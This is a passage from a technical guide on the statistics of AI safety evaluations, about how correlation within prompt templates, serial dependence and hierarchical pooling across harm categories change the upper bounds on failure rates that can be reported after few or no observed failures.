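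Correlation makes the observed failure rate less precise. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of outcomes in a cluster has covariance ρp(1 − p). A cluster of m trials contains m variances and, counting each pair in both orders, m(m − 1) covariances. The variance of its failure count is therefore

m p(1 − p) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, takes from the survey statistician Kish. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would give the same variance. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 500 prompts have an effective sample size of 500 / 3.4 ≈ 147.

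Sampling the same prompts more often can raise the effective sample size only up to the number of prompts divided by ρ, the correlation between responses to the same prompt. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems and found a median ρ of 0.74 with detailed instructions. At that value, even unlimited runs would give an effective sample size of only 134 independent problems.

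### Claims about the tested templates and about new ones

Whether the correlation matters depends on the claim. If the claim covers only the 20 templates in the test, the 0.60% bound still holds for their average failure rate. If template t has failure rate p_t and the developer fills in each template independently and at random, the chance of a clean run is the product of (1 − p_t)^25 over the 20 templates. For a given average rate, this product is largest when all templates have the same rate, so differences between templates only make a clean run less likely.

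The correlation does matter for a claim about other templates. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues, who found that the need for a correction depends on how the researcher drew the sample, not just on whether outcomes within a cluster are correlated.

The same distinction applies to repeated responses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) models each response as an independent Bernoulli trial. This assumption is reasonable for one prompt, since its responses are independent once its failure rate is fixed. But if the tester pools responses to several prompts and applies the result to new prompts, the assumption makes the result look more precise than it is. The calculations below are for claims about new templates and treat the 20 templates in the test as a random sample.

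### Clustered standard errors after a clean run

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests with related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. For clusters of equal size, with k_t failures in cluster t, the formula is

SE² = (1/n²) Σ (k_t − m p̂)²

where the sum runs over clusters. Miller describes this as a "sliding scale" between treating every question as independent and treating each cluster as one observation.

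When a run has no failures, every k_t is zero and p̂ is zero, so the clustered standard error is also zero. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, as the ordinary Wald interval does. Bootstrapping whole templates gives the same interval. A developer who accounts for clustering in either of these ways can therefore still report that the model never fails. A useful bound requires a model of how failure rates vary between templates.

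### The Beta-binomial model

The Beta-binomial model gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution. Outcomes within a cluster are independent once its rate is fixed. The developer wants to bound the average failure rate, p = a/(a + b).

Two outcomes from one cluster are correlated only because they share a rate, so their covariance is the variance of the Beta distribution, p(1 − p)/(a + b + 1). Dividing by the variance of a single outcome gives

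ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

For ρ = 0.1, a + b is 9.

The probability of a clean cluster follows one trial at a time. The first trial passes with probability b/(a + b). A pass changes the distribution of the cluster's rate to Beta(a, b + 1), so the next trial passes with probability (b + 1)/(a + b + 1), and so on. For m trials, the probability that all pass is

Π (j = 0 to m − 1) (b + j)/(a + b + j)

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* uses the same product to predict how often a model will solve a coding problem on every run.

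The 20 templates are independent, so the probability of a clean test is this product raised to the 20th power. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability equal to 0.05. With ρ = 0.1, a is 9p and b is 9(1 − p), and solving numerically gives p = 1.21%. The table compares this method with using the effective sample size in the exact formula for independent trials.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
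|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 0.05 | 227 | 1.31% | 0.92% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 2.02% | 1.21% |
| 0.3 | 61 | 4.79% | 2.39% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.49% | 3.89% |
| 0.75 | 26 | 10.8% | 6.95% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The effective sample size and the Beta-binomial model give the same bound at ρ = 0, where all 500 prompts count, and at ρ = 1, where only the 20 templates do. In between, the effective sample size gives a higher bound because it reproduces the variance of the failure count, while the probability of a clean run depends on how many templates have any failures. At a failure rate of 1.21% and ρ = 0.1, about 6 failures are expected in 500 prompts under the Beta-binomial model, spread over 2.8 templates, or 2.2 per failing template. Using 147 independent trials treats failures as if they came in batches of 3.4. The same number of failures then falls in fewer batches, which raises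 the probability of a clean run from 5% to 17%. The design effect of 3.4 is larger than 2.2 because variance gives extra weight to the few templates with many failures.

The Beta-binomial bound also assumes that failure rates across templates follow a Beta distribution, but other distributions can have the same ρ. If most templates never fail and the rest all share one failure rate, the bound at ρ = 0.1 is 1.68%, with about 15% of templates failing on 11.5% of their prompts each. No other distribution of template rates with the same average and the same ρ makes a clean run more likely, so 1.68% is the highest bound that ρ = 0.1 allows. The 2.02% bound from the effective sample size is therefore more cautious than necessary, while the 1.21% Beta-binomial bound relies on an assumption about shape that can't be checked from a clean run.

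### How well the model fits real outcomes

The Qwen results can be used to check that assumption. A Beta-binomial model fitted to five responses per prompt has a ρ of about 0.63 and predicts that about 1,460 prompts would fail at least once in 150 responses, close to the 1,554 that did. The prediction is less accurate for the other model in the study, Gemma 3n E4B, which gave unsafe responses only 0.63% of the time. The same method gives a ρ of about 0.48 and predicts about 210 failing prompts, but 290 failed. The Beta-binomial model therefore seems to underestimate how many prompts have a low but nonzero failure rate, at least in this case.

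A plain binomial model fits repeated outcomes poorly. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) counted how many judgments in an ensemble of language-model judges were correct. The counts peaked near none and near all, whereas a binomial distribution has only one peak. A Beta distribution with a and b both below 1 can reproduce this pattern, and the paper uses a mixture of Beta-binomial distributions.

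*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared binomial and Beta-binomial models on repeated ratings of the same items. Across 42 settings, the binomial interval for the rate of false acceptances never contained the value calculated from human labels, while the Beta-binomial interval contained it in 31. On one of the two datasets, the binomial intervals were about twelve times narrower than the Beta-binomial ones. Allowing for correlation removed most of the false precision, but the Beta-binomial interval still missed in 11 settings, so it is too narrow for a safety claim.

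### Why a clean run cannot reveal ρ

After a clean run, the observed variance is zero both between and within templates, so the formula for ρ becomes 0/0. The likelihood can't separate a low failure rate from a high correlation either, because either would explain the result well. If the true failure rate is 1%, the probability of a clean run of the 500 prompts is 0.66% with ρ = 0, 8.4% with ρ = 0.1 and 82% with ρ = 1.

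The same uncertainty affects the evidence against a particular failure rate. For 500 independent passes, the likelihood ratio for a failure rate of 1% against 0.5% is 0.081. With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, it is 0.29. Kaur states the results for "approximately independent" trials, but a correlation that many testers would consider small changes the ratio substantially.

The developer has to get ρ from outside the test, for example by choosing a prior for it. Bowyer and colleagues do this in a simulation of clustered questions. They draw the average success rate from a uniform distribution and the concentration d = a + b from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution. Each cluster gets its own success rate, and the questions in it are independent given that rate. To analyse the data, they draw 10,000 pairs of values from the same priors, weight each pair by the Beta-binomial probability of the observed results,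 and take the percentiles of the weighted sample.

In the main experiment, only this Bayesian method had the right coverage at every test size. Intervals from ordinary and clustered standard errors contained the true rate too rarely when the tests were small. The result supports modelling the clusters, but it is weak evidence for the prior on d, because the experiment used the same prior to generate its data. The appendix's versions with fixed success rates also draw d from Gamma(1, 1).

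This prior assumes strong correlation. Under it, ρ = 1/(d + 1) has a median of 0.59 and only about a 0.01% probability of being below 0.1. For the 500 clean prompts, the statistical model gives a one-sided upper bound of about 8.0%, more than six times the bound at ρ = 0.1. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prior, but a developer who runs the published code on a clean test could easily mistake the higher bound for a finding about the AI model.

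Another source for ρ is a similar test that did have failures, such as the same templates run on an older model. Published values vary widely:

| Source | What the clusters are | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| *EVA-Bench* (2026) | Repeated trials of a voice agent on one scenario, task completion | 0.27 to 0.31 |
| *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) | Repeated agent runs on one GAIA task | 0.30 to 0.77 |
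| The same | Repeated runs on one FRAMES question, which tests retrieval and reasoning | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* | Repeated runs on one coding problem | 0.74 and 0.77 (medians for two prompt styles) |

These figures are for repeated attempts at the same task, which probably have more in common than different prompts from one template. They also measure success at useful work, often with moderate success rates, rather than rare safety failures. ρ also varies with the metric, and some other metrics in *EVA-Bench* had a ρ near zero. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* calculates ρ both for all runs and for genuine attempts only, because an agent can finish a run without really trying the task. A developer who borrows a value should check that the earlier test used the same kind of cluster and counted failures the same way.

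Published values of ρ, the correlation between responses to the same prompt, narrow the range of plausible upper bounds on the failure rate when prompts are sampled repeatedly. Suppose a developer samples five responses to each of 500 unrelated prompts and none of the 2,500 responses is a failure. If all responses were independent, the upper bound would be 0.12%. With ρ between 0.3 and 0.75, the Beta-binomial bound is between 0.20% and 0.38%. For any ρ, it cannot exceed 0.60%, the bound from counting each prompt once.

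The remaining option is to report a bound for a stated range of ρ. If the developer can justify a ρ of at most 0.3 for the 20 templates, the Beta-binomial bound is 2.4%. If they can't justify any limit, the bound is 13.9%. The 13.9% bound holds for any correlation within templates and any distribution of their failure rates, because a template with failure rate p_t is no more likely to pass all 25 prompts than to pass one. Reporting bounds at several values of ρ is more honest than choosing a single value after a clean run, and it lets a reader who knows more about the templates choose the relevant bound.

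### More templates or more prompts per template

A tester who plans for clustering can avoid most of the problem by spreading the same number of prompts over more templates. With 500 templates and one prompt from each, the bound is 0.60% whatever ρ is. At ρ = 0.1, the bound is 0.72% with 100 templates and five prompts from each, and 1.21% with 20 templates and 25 prompts from each.

The difference grows with more prompts. Suppose the developer runs 5,000, none fails, and ρ is 0.1. Writing 250 prompts from each of the 20 templates gives a Beta-binomial bound of 0.49%, while writing 25 from each of 200 templates gives 0.12%. The first figure also depends heavily on the shape of the Beta distribution. If most templates never fail and the rest share one rate, the bound is 1.6% with 20 templates, hardly lower than with 500 prompts, and 0.16% with 200 templates. Twenty-five prompts are enough to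 expose most templates that fail 10% of the time, so further prompts from the same templates add little, and the main uncertainty is about templates not included in the test.

### Three failures in one template or in three

Once there are failures, how they are spread across templates gives information about ρ. Suppose three of the 500 prompts fail. If the trials were independent, all three failures would come from one template in only about one in 450 such tests. The table compares that case with one failure in each of three templates. The bounds come from a Beta-binomial model with a uniform prior on p.

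| | All three in one template | One in each of three templates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ρ (from the variances) | 0.08 | about 0 |
| Clustered standard error | 0.58 points | 0.32 points |
| Upper bound at the estimated ρ | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Upper bound if ρ is 0.1 | 2.0% | 3.1% |

With ρ estimated from the data, three failures in one template give a higher bound than three failures spread over three templates, because the clustering suggests that templates differ and that 20 of them are a small sample. With ρ fixed at 0.1, failures in three templates give the higher bound because they are closer to three separate events, while three failures in one template could all come from that template being bad.

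Even three failures can provide considerable evidence about ρ. With p set to its best-fitting value in each case, three failures in one template are about 80 times as likely with ρ = 0.1 as with independent trials. One failure in each of three templates is about six times as likely with independent trials as with ρ = 0.1. This is moderate evidence for independence but doesn't rule out ρ = 0.1, so a cautious developer would not use the 1.5% bound just because the estimated ρ is zero.

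Clustered standard errors are now above zero, but 20 clusters are too few for them to be reliable. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. With fewer, the standard errors tend to be too small. The paper reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Rare failures make this worse because most clusters contain no failures and add almost nothing to the estimated variance.

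### Clusters inside other clusters

Agent tests often have several levels of clustering. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) study tests in which agents operate mobile apps. Each app has several scenarios, such as sending a payment, and each scenario has several configurations, which vary details such as the amount, the account data and the colour scheme. The agent attempts each configuration several times. D'Oro and colleagues warn that intervals which ignore this structure can miss the true rate more than half the time.

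A simulation based on real results had 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 attempts at each configuration. A bootstrap that resampled only the attempts gave 95% intervals that contained the true rate 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and also resampling scenarios raised it to 95%. Resampling scenarios mattered so much because success rates varied far more between scenarios in the same app, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, than between configurations of the same scenario, where it was about 5 points.

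The size of the error depends on these values. In another simulation, with a standard deviation of 8 points between scenarios, resampling only the attempts gave 60% coverage. The bootstrap also never resampled the apps, because D'Oro and colleagues treat them as a fixed, hand-picked set. Its intervals therefore describe performance on those 15 apps, just as the 0.60% bound describes the 20 templates.

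The main simulation had an average success rate of 41%, so it doesn't test the method on rare failures. If an agent passed every attempt, even the full hierarchical bootstrap would give an interval of zero width. D'Oro and colleagues avoid this for single configurations by using Wilson intervals, but they use a bootstrap to compute the interval for the whole benchmark.

### Long clean runs and serial dependence

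Outcomes can also depend on the order of the trials. An agent may leave its environment in a bad state, for example, so that one failure makes another more likely. Salako and Zhao use a model introduced by Klotz in 1973, in which each outcome depends on the one before it. Write p for the overall failure rate and s for the probability that a failure follows a failure. The correlation between neighbouring outcomes is (s − p)/(1 − p), and the probability of n passes in a row is

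(1 − p) [1 − p(1 − s)/(1 − p)]^(n − 1)

If s equals p, the trials are independent and the expression becomes (1 − p)^n. If s is 1, every later trial repeats the first outcome. A clean run of any length then has probability 1 − p, so the trials after the first add no evidence.

Salako and Zhao combine this model with conservative Bayesian inference and its worst-case priors. The assessor from the earlier example is 50% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%. If trials are independent, 500 passes give at least 99.3% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. If the assessor also gives a 1% probability to positively correlated trials, the worst-case prior puts that probability on a model whose failure rate is just above 1% and whose trials all have the same outcome.

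| Passes without a failure | Minimum confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 500 | 97.3% |
| 850 | 97.9% |
| 20,000 | 87% |
| 50,000 | 25% |

Confidence first rises as the passes rule out independent trials with a high failure rate. It then falls, because the worst prior puts the favourable half of the probability at a failure rate of 0.01%. A model with that rate would probably have failed at least once in 50,000 trials, whereas under perfect correlation a clean run is equally likely whatever its length. If the favourable belief is instead that the model never fails, minimum confidence rises towards 98.1% and does not fall.

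An isolated failure can reverse the decline in confidence, because a perfectly correlated model produces only passes or only failures, and a record with both rules it out. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach 100% as further passes accumulate. Each failure greatly increases the number of passes required, however, and consecutive failures increase it further. The assessor must also start with more confidence in a low failure rate than in positive correlation. Otherwise, a few isolated failures reduce the minimum confidence to zero, and later passes cannot raise it.

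Small doubts about independence can greatly raise the upper bound on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, with 100,000 passes and no failures, the 99% upper bound is 0.0047% if the assessor is certain that the trials are independent. If the assessor instead assigns a prior probability of 0.35% to positive correlation, the bound rises to 10%. An assessor would struggle to justify choosing 0.35% over 0.1% or 1%, so these figures are better treated as a warning than as bounds to publish.

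Perfect serial correlation is implausible for a language model that answers each prompt in a fresh session. But Salako and Zhao point out that other problems have the same effect, including test inputs that happen to be easy and a checking procedure that misses failures. More trials of the same kind can't rule these out. Running the test on a model known to fail gives some protection by showing that the prompts can provoke failures and the grader can detect them.

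## Estimating many tests or harm categories together

Safety suites often divide their prompts among harm categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, which leaves few prompts for each. Suppose a developer tests ten categories with 50 independent prompts each. The model passes every prompt in nine categories and fails 5 of the 50 in the tenth. Taken alone, a category with no failures has an upper bound of 5.8% on its failure rate. Whether the other 450 prompts can tighten that bound depends on how similar the categories are.

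A tutorial for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, describes three ways to analyse such data. Complete pooling gives every category the same rate. No pooling treats the rates as unrelated. Partial pooling gives each category its own rate but assumes the rates come from one distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the categories together.

The tutorial's example is batting in the 1970 baseball season. Of 18 players with 45 at-bats each, the best got hits in 40% and the worst in 16%. Over the rest of the season, the same two players got hits in 35% and 20%. Extreme early results are partly luck, so moving each estimate towards the group's average, which statisticians call shrinkage, tends to improve it.

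### Two forms of the shared distribution

In both usual forms, category i has its own failure rate p_i, and its trials are independent given that rate. The first form draws the rates from a Beta distribution:

p_i ~ Beta(a, b)

This is the Beta-binomial model, with harm categories as the clusters. The second form adds normally distributed effects on the log-odds scale:

ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = m + τ z_i, with z_i ~ Normal(0, 1)

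Categories are nearly identical when a + b is large or τ is small. The log-odds form makes it easy to add predictors or further levels, such as subcategories within categories. The Beta form has a simple formula for shrinkage, which Tak and Morris (2015), in *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model*, give for known a and b. With k_i failures in n_i trials and an average rate μ = a/(a + b), the estimate for category i is

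(1 − B) × k_i/n_i + B × μ, where B = (a + b)/(a + b + n_i)

If μ is 1% and a + b is 50, a category with 5 failures in 50 prompts has B = 0.5 and an estimate of 5.5%, halfway between its own failure rate of 10% and the average. With only 5 prompts, B would be 0.91, and the category's own results would get a weight of only 0.09.

### Nine clean categories and one with failures

In practice a and b are unknown and need priors of their own, called hyperpriors. The partially pooled row below uses uniform priors on μ and on the intraclass correlation ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Tak and Morris note that Albert used the same prior on ρ in 1988, written in terms of a + b.

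| Method | Estimate, clean category | Upper bound, clean category | Estimate, failing category | Upper bound, failing category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0% | 5.8% | 10% | 19.9% |
| Completely pooled | 1% | 2.1% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Partially pooled | 0.08% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 17% |

Complete pooling can't be justified here. If every category had the same failure rate, the chance of all five failures falling in one category would be about 1 in 12,000. Partial pooling barely changes the estimate for the category with the failures, because such different results are evidence that the rates vary widely.

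For a clean category, the partially pooled estimate lies between the other two, but its upper bound is far below both of theirs. It is also below the 0.60% upper bound that 500 passes with no failures would support under a single shared rate. The bound is this low because the best-fitting Beta distribution, with a ≈ 0.04 and b ≈ 4.5, puts about 80% of categories at failure rates below 0.1% and only about 6% between 1% and 5%. Under this distribution, 50 passes are strong evidence that a category belongs to the very safe majority.

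Ten categories are too few to check the assumed shape of the distribution of failure rates across categories. A category with a true failure rate of 3% would pass all 50 prompts 22% of the time. In that case, the separate upper bound of 5.8% would be correct, but the partially pooled bound of 0.4% would be far too low.

### When every category is clean

If the tenth category had also passed, the data would reveal almost nothing about how much the rates vary, as with the 20 clean templates. The bounds nevertheless depend heavily on ρ. These use a uniform prior on the average rate:

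| Assumed ρ | Upper bound for a tested category | Upper bound for the average over all such categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 0.02 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 24% |

Once ρ exceeds a small value, the two bounds move in opposite directions as it increases. A high ρ means that most categories fail either often or hardly ever, so 50 passes in a category make it nearly certain that the category hardly ever fails. But the developer then has only ten observations of how categories turn out, so many untested categories could still fail often. The cautious choice of ρ therefore depends on whether the developer's claim is about tested or untested categories.

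The log-odds form has another problem when the prior on m is flat. After a test with no failures, the posterior doesn't fall off as m goes to minus infinity, so no credible interval exists, just as with the Haldane prior.

Tak and Morris prove the corresponding result for rates that follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, with a flat prior on the log-odds of their average. If no category has any failures, the posterior is invalid whatever the prior for a + b. In their smallest example, an analyst tosses two biased coins twice each. If the prior for a + b is proper, meaning its total probability is 1, the posterior is valid unless all four tosses come up heads or all four come up tails.

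Improper priors for a + b can fail too. In a 2013 textbook, Gelman and colleagues suggest a prior proportional to (a + b)^(−1.5), which gives a valid posterior only if at least two categories have both passes and failures. It fails in the ten-category example, where only one does. Tak and Morris found that several earlier papers had used invalid posteriors or misstated the conditions for a valid one, so experienced analysts can miss the problem. Proper priors on both the average and the spread always give a valid posterior.

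A valid posterior can still be a poor one. Suppose all 500 prompts pass and the categories share a single rate, so that only the prior on m matters:

| Prior on the log-odds m | Upper bound after 500 passes |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.7% |
| Standard logistic (uniform on the rate itself) | 0.60% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | 0.14% |
| Normal, standard deviation 100 | 0.0003% |

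The widest normal prior, which looks the least informative, gives by far the most optimistic bound because it puts nearly half its probability on rates too small for any test to distinguish from zero. The narrowest errs toward pessimism. It gives rates below 0.60% a prior probability of about one in six million, so 500 passes cannot bring the estimate that low. A prior predictive check, which involves drawing failure rates from the prior before looking at the data, would reveal both problems.

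The prior on the spread needs the same scrutiny. These upper bounds for a clean category use a uniform prior on the average rate and three published choices for the spread:

| Prior on the spread | One other category has 5 failures | All ten categories are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on ρ | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Pareto prior on a + b, from the Stan tutorial | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Exponential prior on a + b with mean 10 | 0.8% | 0.2% |

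All three hyperpriors are reasonable defaults, but the figures they produce differ by a factor of about six when no category has a failure. If a developer published only one of these figures, it would mostly reflect the prior. Publishing the range, along with the 5.8% that requires no assumption about the other categories, shows readers how much of the improvement comes from the hyperprior.

### HiBayES

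The exponential prior in the last row comes from *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute framework for analysing AI evaluations. It uses normally distributed effects on the log-odds scale at several levels, such as models, subject areas and subareas. One example combines 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hierarchical estimates are 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, and the overall estimate is about midway between them. A raw average over all questions would have been close to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions.

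The framework's agentic example uses GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, on 165 tasks, with about 10 repeats per task. This gave 11,650 observations. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time.

A plain binomial distribution fits such two-peaked results poorly, as it did for the ensemble of language-model judges. The binomial version included an effect for each task, but that effect shifted the log-odds equally for every model tested, so it could not easily fit a task that one model always solves and another never does. The Beta-binomial version draws a separate success rate for each combination of task, model and reasoning effort, so the two models' rates on that task can differ.

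Luettgau and colleagues compared the versions using WAIC, which estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. The Beta-binomial version did better than both the binomial version and a third that left out reasoning effort. They recommend the Beta-binomial version for agentic evaluations in general. The comparison is good evidence for modelling extra variation in results like these, where both outcomes are common, but it didn't include a benchmark with almost no failures.

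Two of the framework's conventions need care in safety tests. Its prior for the overall log-odds is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the narrowest in the table above, which would pull estimates of very low failure rates upwards. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. Two models that each pass all 50 prompts have identical intervals, so they would count as equivalent even though their true failure rates could differ.

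The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary presents smaller datasets as a practical benefit, since a single agentic task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Estimating categories together provides this benefit when results in some categories are informative about others. If no category has any failures, most of the reduction in required data comes from the prior.

### Aggregate scores, few repeats and small domains

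*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) applies the Beta form to average scores over 19 image-recognition tasks. The tasks had between 711 and 73,728 test images each, and individual answers were simulated from the published accuracies of 16 models. With so much data, pooling hardly changed the intervals. For the top model, the 83.4% interval was 67.7% to 68.2% with the hierarchical model and 67.8% to 68.1% with a bootstrap.

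A small simulation in the same paper shows how much a strong prior can affect the result. Model B was truly better than model A on one task with 200 questions and equal to it on two much larger tasks. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy included zero, while the hierarchical interval correctly excluded it. But the hierarchical prior was centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, with the weight of about 4,000 earlier answers per task, so the conclusion that B was better was already built into the prior.

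For the image tasks, Longjohn and colleagues gave a and b exponential priors with a mean of 10,000 each, intending to allow a wide range of values. But the same prior would be very strong on the ten harm categories. Nearly all of its probability lies where a + b is in the thousands, which makes the categories' failure rates almost identical. The estimates would be almost completely pooled, and the category with failures on 10% of its prompts would get an estimate of a little over 1%.

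Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, address a different problem, having too few repeats of each task. They fit a mixture of one to four Beta distributions to the success rates and use it to predict results over many more attempts than they observed. For example, they predict the probability that a model succeeds on all of 60 attempts. In a safety test, this would be the probability that an attacker could try a prompt 60 times without producing a failure.

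Tironi and colleagues used 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded trials per task. They predicted two measures over 60 attempts from five trials per task, then compared the predictions with estimates from all 80 trials. The simple alternative to their method treats each task's observed success rate as its true rate.

| Tasks | Average error, observed rates | Average error, Beta mixture |
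|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, first collection | 12.9 points | 4.8 points |
| Competition mathematics, second collection | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Graduate-level questions | 13.7 points | 1.4 points |

The fitting procedure selected a single Beta distribution in 95% of cases, so most of the gain came from sharing information between tasks, not from the mixture. With 30 tasks and five trials each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide on average. For one mathematics contest, all 60 intervals shown contained the 80-trial estimate. Tironi and colleagues recommend a direct count instead when the developer has already run as many attempts as the target requires.

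All the repeated-task data came from reasoning benchmarks. If every trial in a safety test passed, the best-fitting failure rates would all be zero, and the predicted chance of 60 passes in a row would be 100%. The interval formula would not apply, because it requires a best fit away from the edge of the permitted range.

Survey statisticians have long faced a similar problem when a national survey includes only a few people from each district. *Small area estimation* is their name for methods that combine each district's own data with information from the others. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply them to AI benchmarks. Their starting point is the Fay–Herriot model, which gives a domain's own estimate the weight

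σ²/(σ² + d_i)

Here σ² is the variance between domains that remains after accounting for any predictors, and d_i is the sampling variance of the domain's estimate. The rest of the weight goes to a regression prediction.

Kawano and colleagues tested the methods on Microsoft's phi-4 model, using 34 types of task with about 27 graded questions each. The sample averages had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Shrinking them towards a common average barely helped. Adding each question's difficulty for earlier models, and sharing more information between related task types, reduced the error to 5.9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the task types. A developer could do something similar by using an older model's failure rates as a predictor.

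The intervals contained the true accuracy 93% to 95% of the time, but that is an average over the task types, and coverage could be poor for one of them. The method also needs adjustment for domains with no failures. Their estimated sampling variance is zero, so the formula puts all the weight on the observed rate of 0% and does no shrinkage. Kawano and colleagues warn that the normal approximation is weakest in the smallest domains.

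Researchers can choose between methods by cross-validation, fitting each method to part of the sample and checking it on the rest. This works when the sample contains both passes and failures. If no category has any failures, the held-out prompts have none either, so a method that always predicts a zero failure rate gets a perfect score.

### Exchangeability and dangerous categories

The main objection to pooling is that it can hide one dangerous category among many safe ones. Complete pooling reported a 1% failure rate for a category where 10% of prompts produced failures. Partial pooling gave a much better estimate for that category, but it could still miss a dangerous category that happened to pass all 50 of its prompts, or one with so few prompts that shrinkage pulls its estimate close to the overall average despite its failures.

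Partial pooling assumes that the rates are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the analyst would assign the same probabilities if the category labels were swapped. *Aspirin*, a worked example that combines six trials of the drug after heart attacks, describes how each study's estimate gains precision from the others but also some bias towards their common mean. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* describes the same assumption in a method for testing one treatment on several subtypes of a disease, where good results in one subtype raise expectations for the rest.

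Harm categories could be estimated together because the same safety training may produce refusals of both fraud and weapons requests, which would make success with one evidence about the other. This is plausible for closely related categories. The argument is much weaker if the developer trained heavily on some harms and neglected others, or if requests in one category use a language or a disguise that the others don't. Because the developer knows about these differences before the test, the categories are not exchangeable. The statistical model can account for known differences with predictors and subgroups, and exchangeability then only has to hold for the remaining differences.

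Even when exchangeability is reasonable, a 95% interval from a hierarchical model is meant to contain the true failure rate for 95% of categories drawn from the shared distribution. That coverage is not guaranteed for a particular category with an unusually high rate, which may be the one that matters most. For example, a weapons category with a 3% failure rate is just as dangerous if the other nine categories are safe.

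A developer can answer much of the objection by publishing the count and the separate bound for every category beside the pooled estimate. In the example, a reader would see 0 failures in 50 and a bound of 5.8% next to the partially pooled 0.4%, and could judge whether the other categories justify the difference. Each separate bound has a 5% chance of error, so the developer would need to adjust the bounds to claim that all ten hold. If even a 1% failure rate would be unacceptable in a category, neither figure is a good substitute for the 299 trials without a failure that a bound of 1% requires.

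## Joint regions for several tests

If a model has no failures on ten tests of 500 independent prompts each, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.60% for every test. Each bound comes from a method with at most a 5% chance of error, but a reader of the whole list will probably assume that all ten bounds hold. If every true failure rate is just above 0.60% and each test has its own prompts, there is a 40% chance that at least one bound is too low, as with ten rounds of retesting.

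The 40% chance of at least one error depends on how often the errors coincide. It would be 5% if the ten bounds were always wrong together and 50% if no two ever were. A joint region is a set of combinations of values for the ten rates, built to contain the true combination in at least 95% of repetitions.

### The Bonferroni region

The simplest joint region relies on Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If there are m tests and each bound has an error chance of α/m, then

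P(all m bounds hold) = 1 − P(at least one is too low) ≥ 1 − m × α/m = 1 − α

*Multiple testing* (2026) gives this derivation for confidence intervals in general. With ten tests and α = 5%, each bound has a 0.5% chance of error. This is the same as for ten rounds of retesting, so a clean run of 500 on each test again gives a bound of 1.05% instead of 0.60%. The joint region is a ten-dimensional box in which every rate is between 0% and 1.05%.

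The derivation doesn't require the tests to be independent. Šidák's method, which does, allows each bound a slightly larger error chance of 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.512%, which lowers the bound from 1.054% to 1.050%. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026), a paper on document search across several subject areas, found a similarly small difference. It uses Bonferroni's method with exact Clopper–Pearson intervals, and switching to Šidák's changed one of its certificates from 0.709 to 0.693.

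Adding tests loosens the bounds only slowly, because each bound is roughly ln(20m)/n for m tests of n prompts each. With 500 prompts per test, the bound for a clean test is 1.51% when there are 100 tests and 1.96% when there are 1,000. A developer with ten tests could keep the bound at 0.60% by running 885 prompts per test. For the harm categories with only 50 prompts each, the correction raises the bound for a clean category from 5.8% to 10.1%.

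An analyst can divide the 5% unequally among the tests. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) certifies several objectives at once, each with its own error chance, provided the analyst fixes these chances before validation and they add up to no more than the total. A developer who cares most about weapons could give that test 2.3% and the other nine 0.3% each. If each test had no failures in 500 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.75% for weapons and 1.16% for each of the others.

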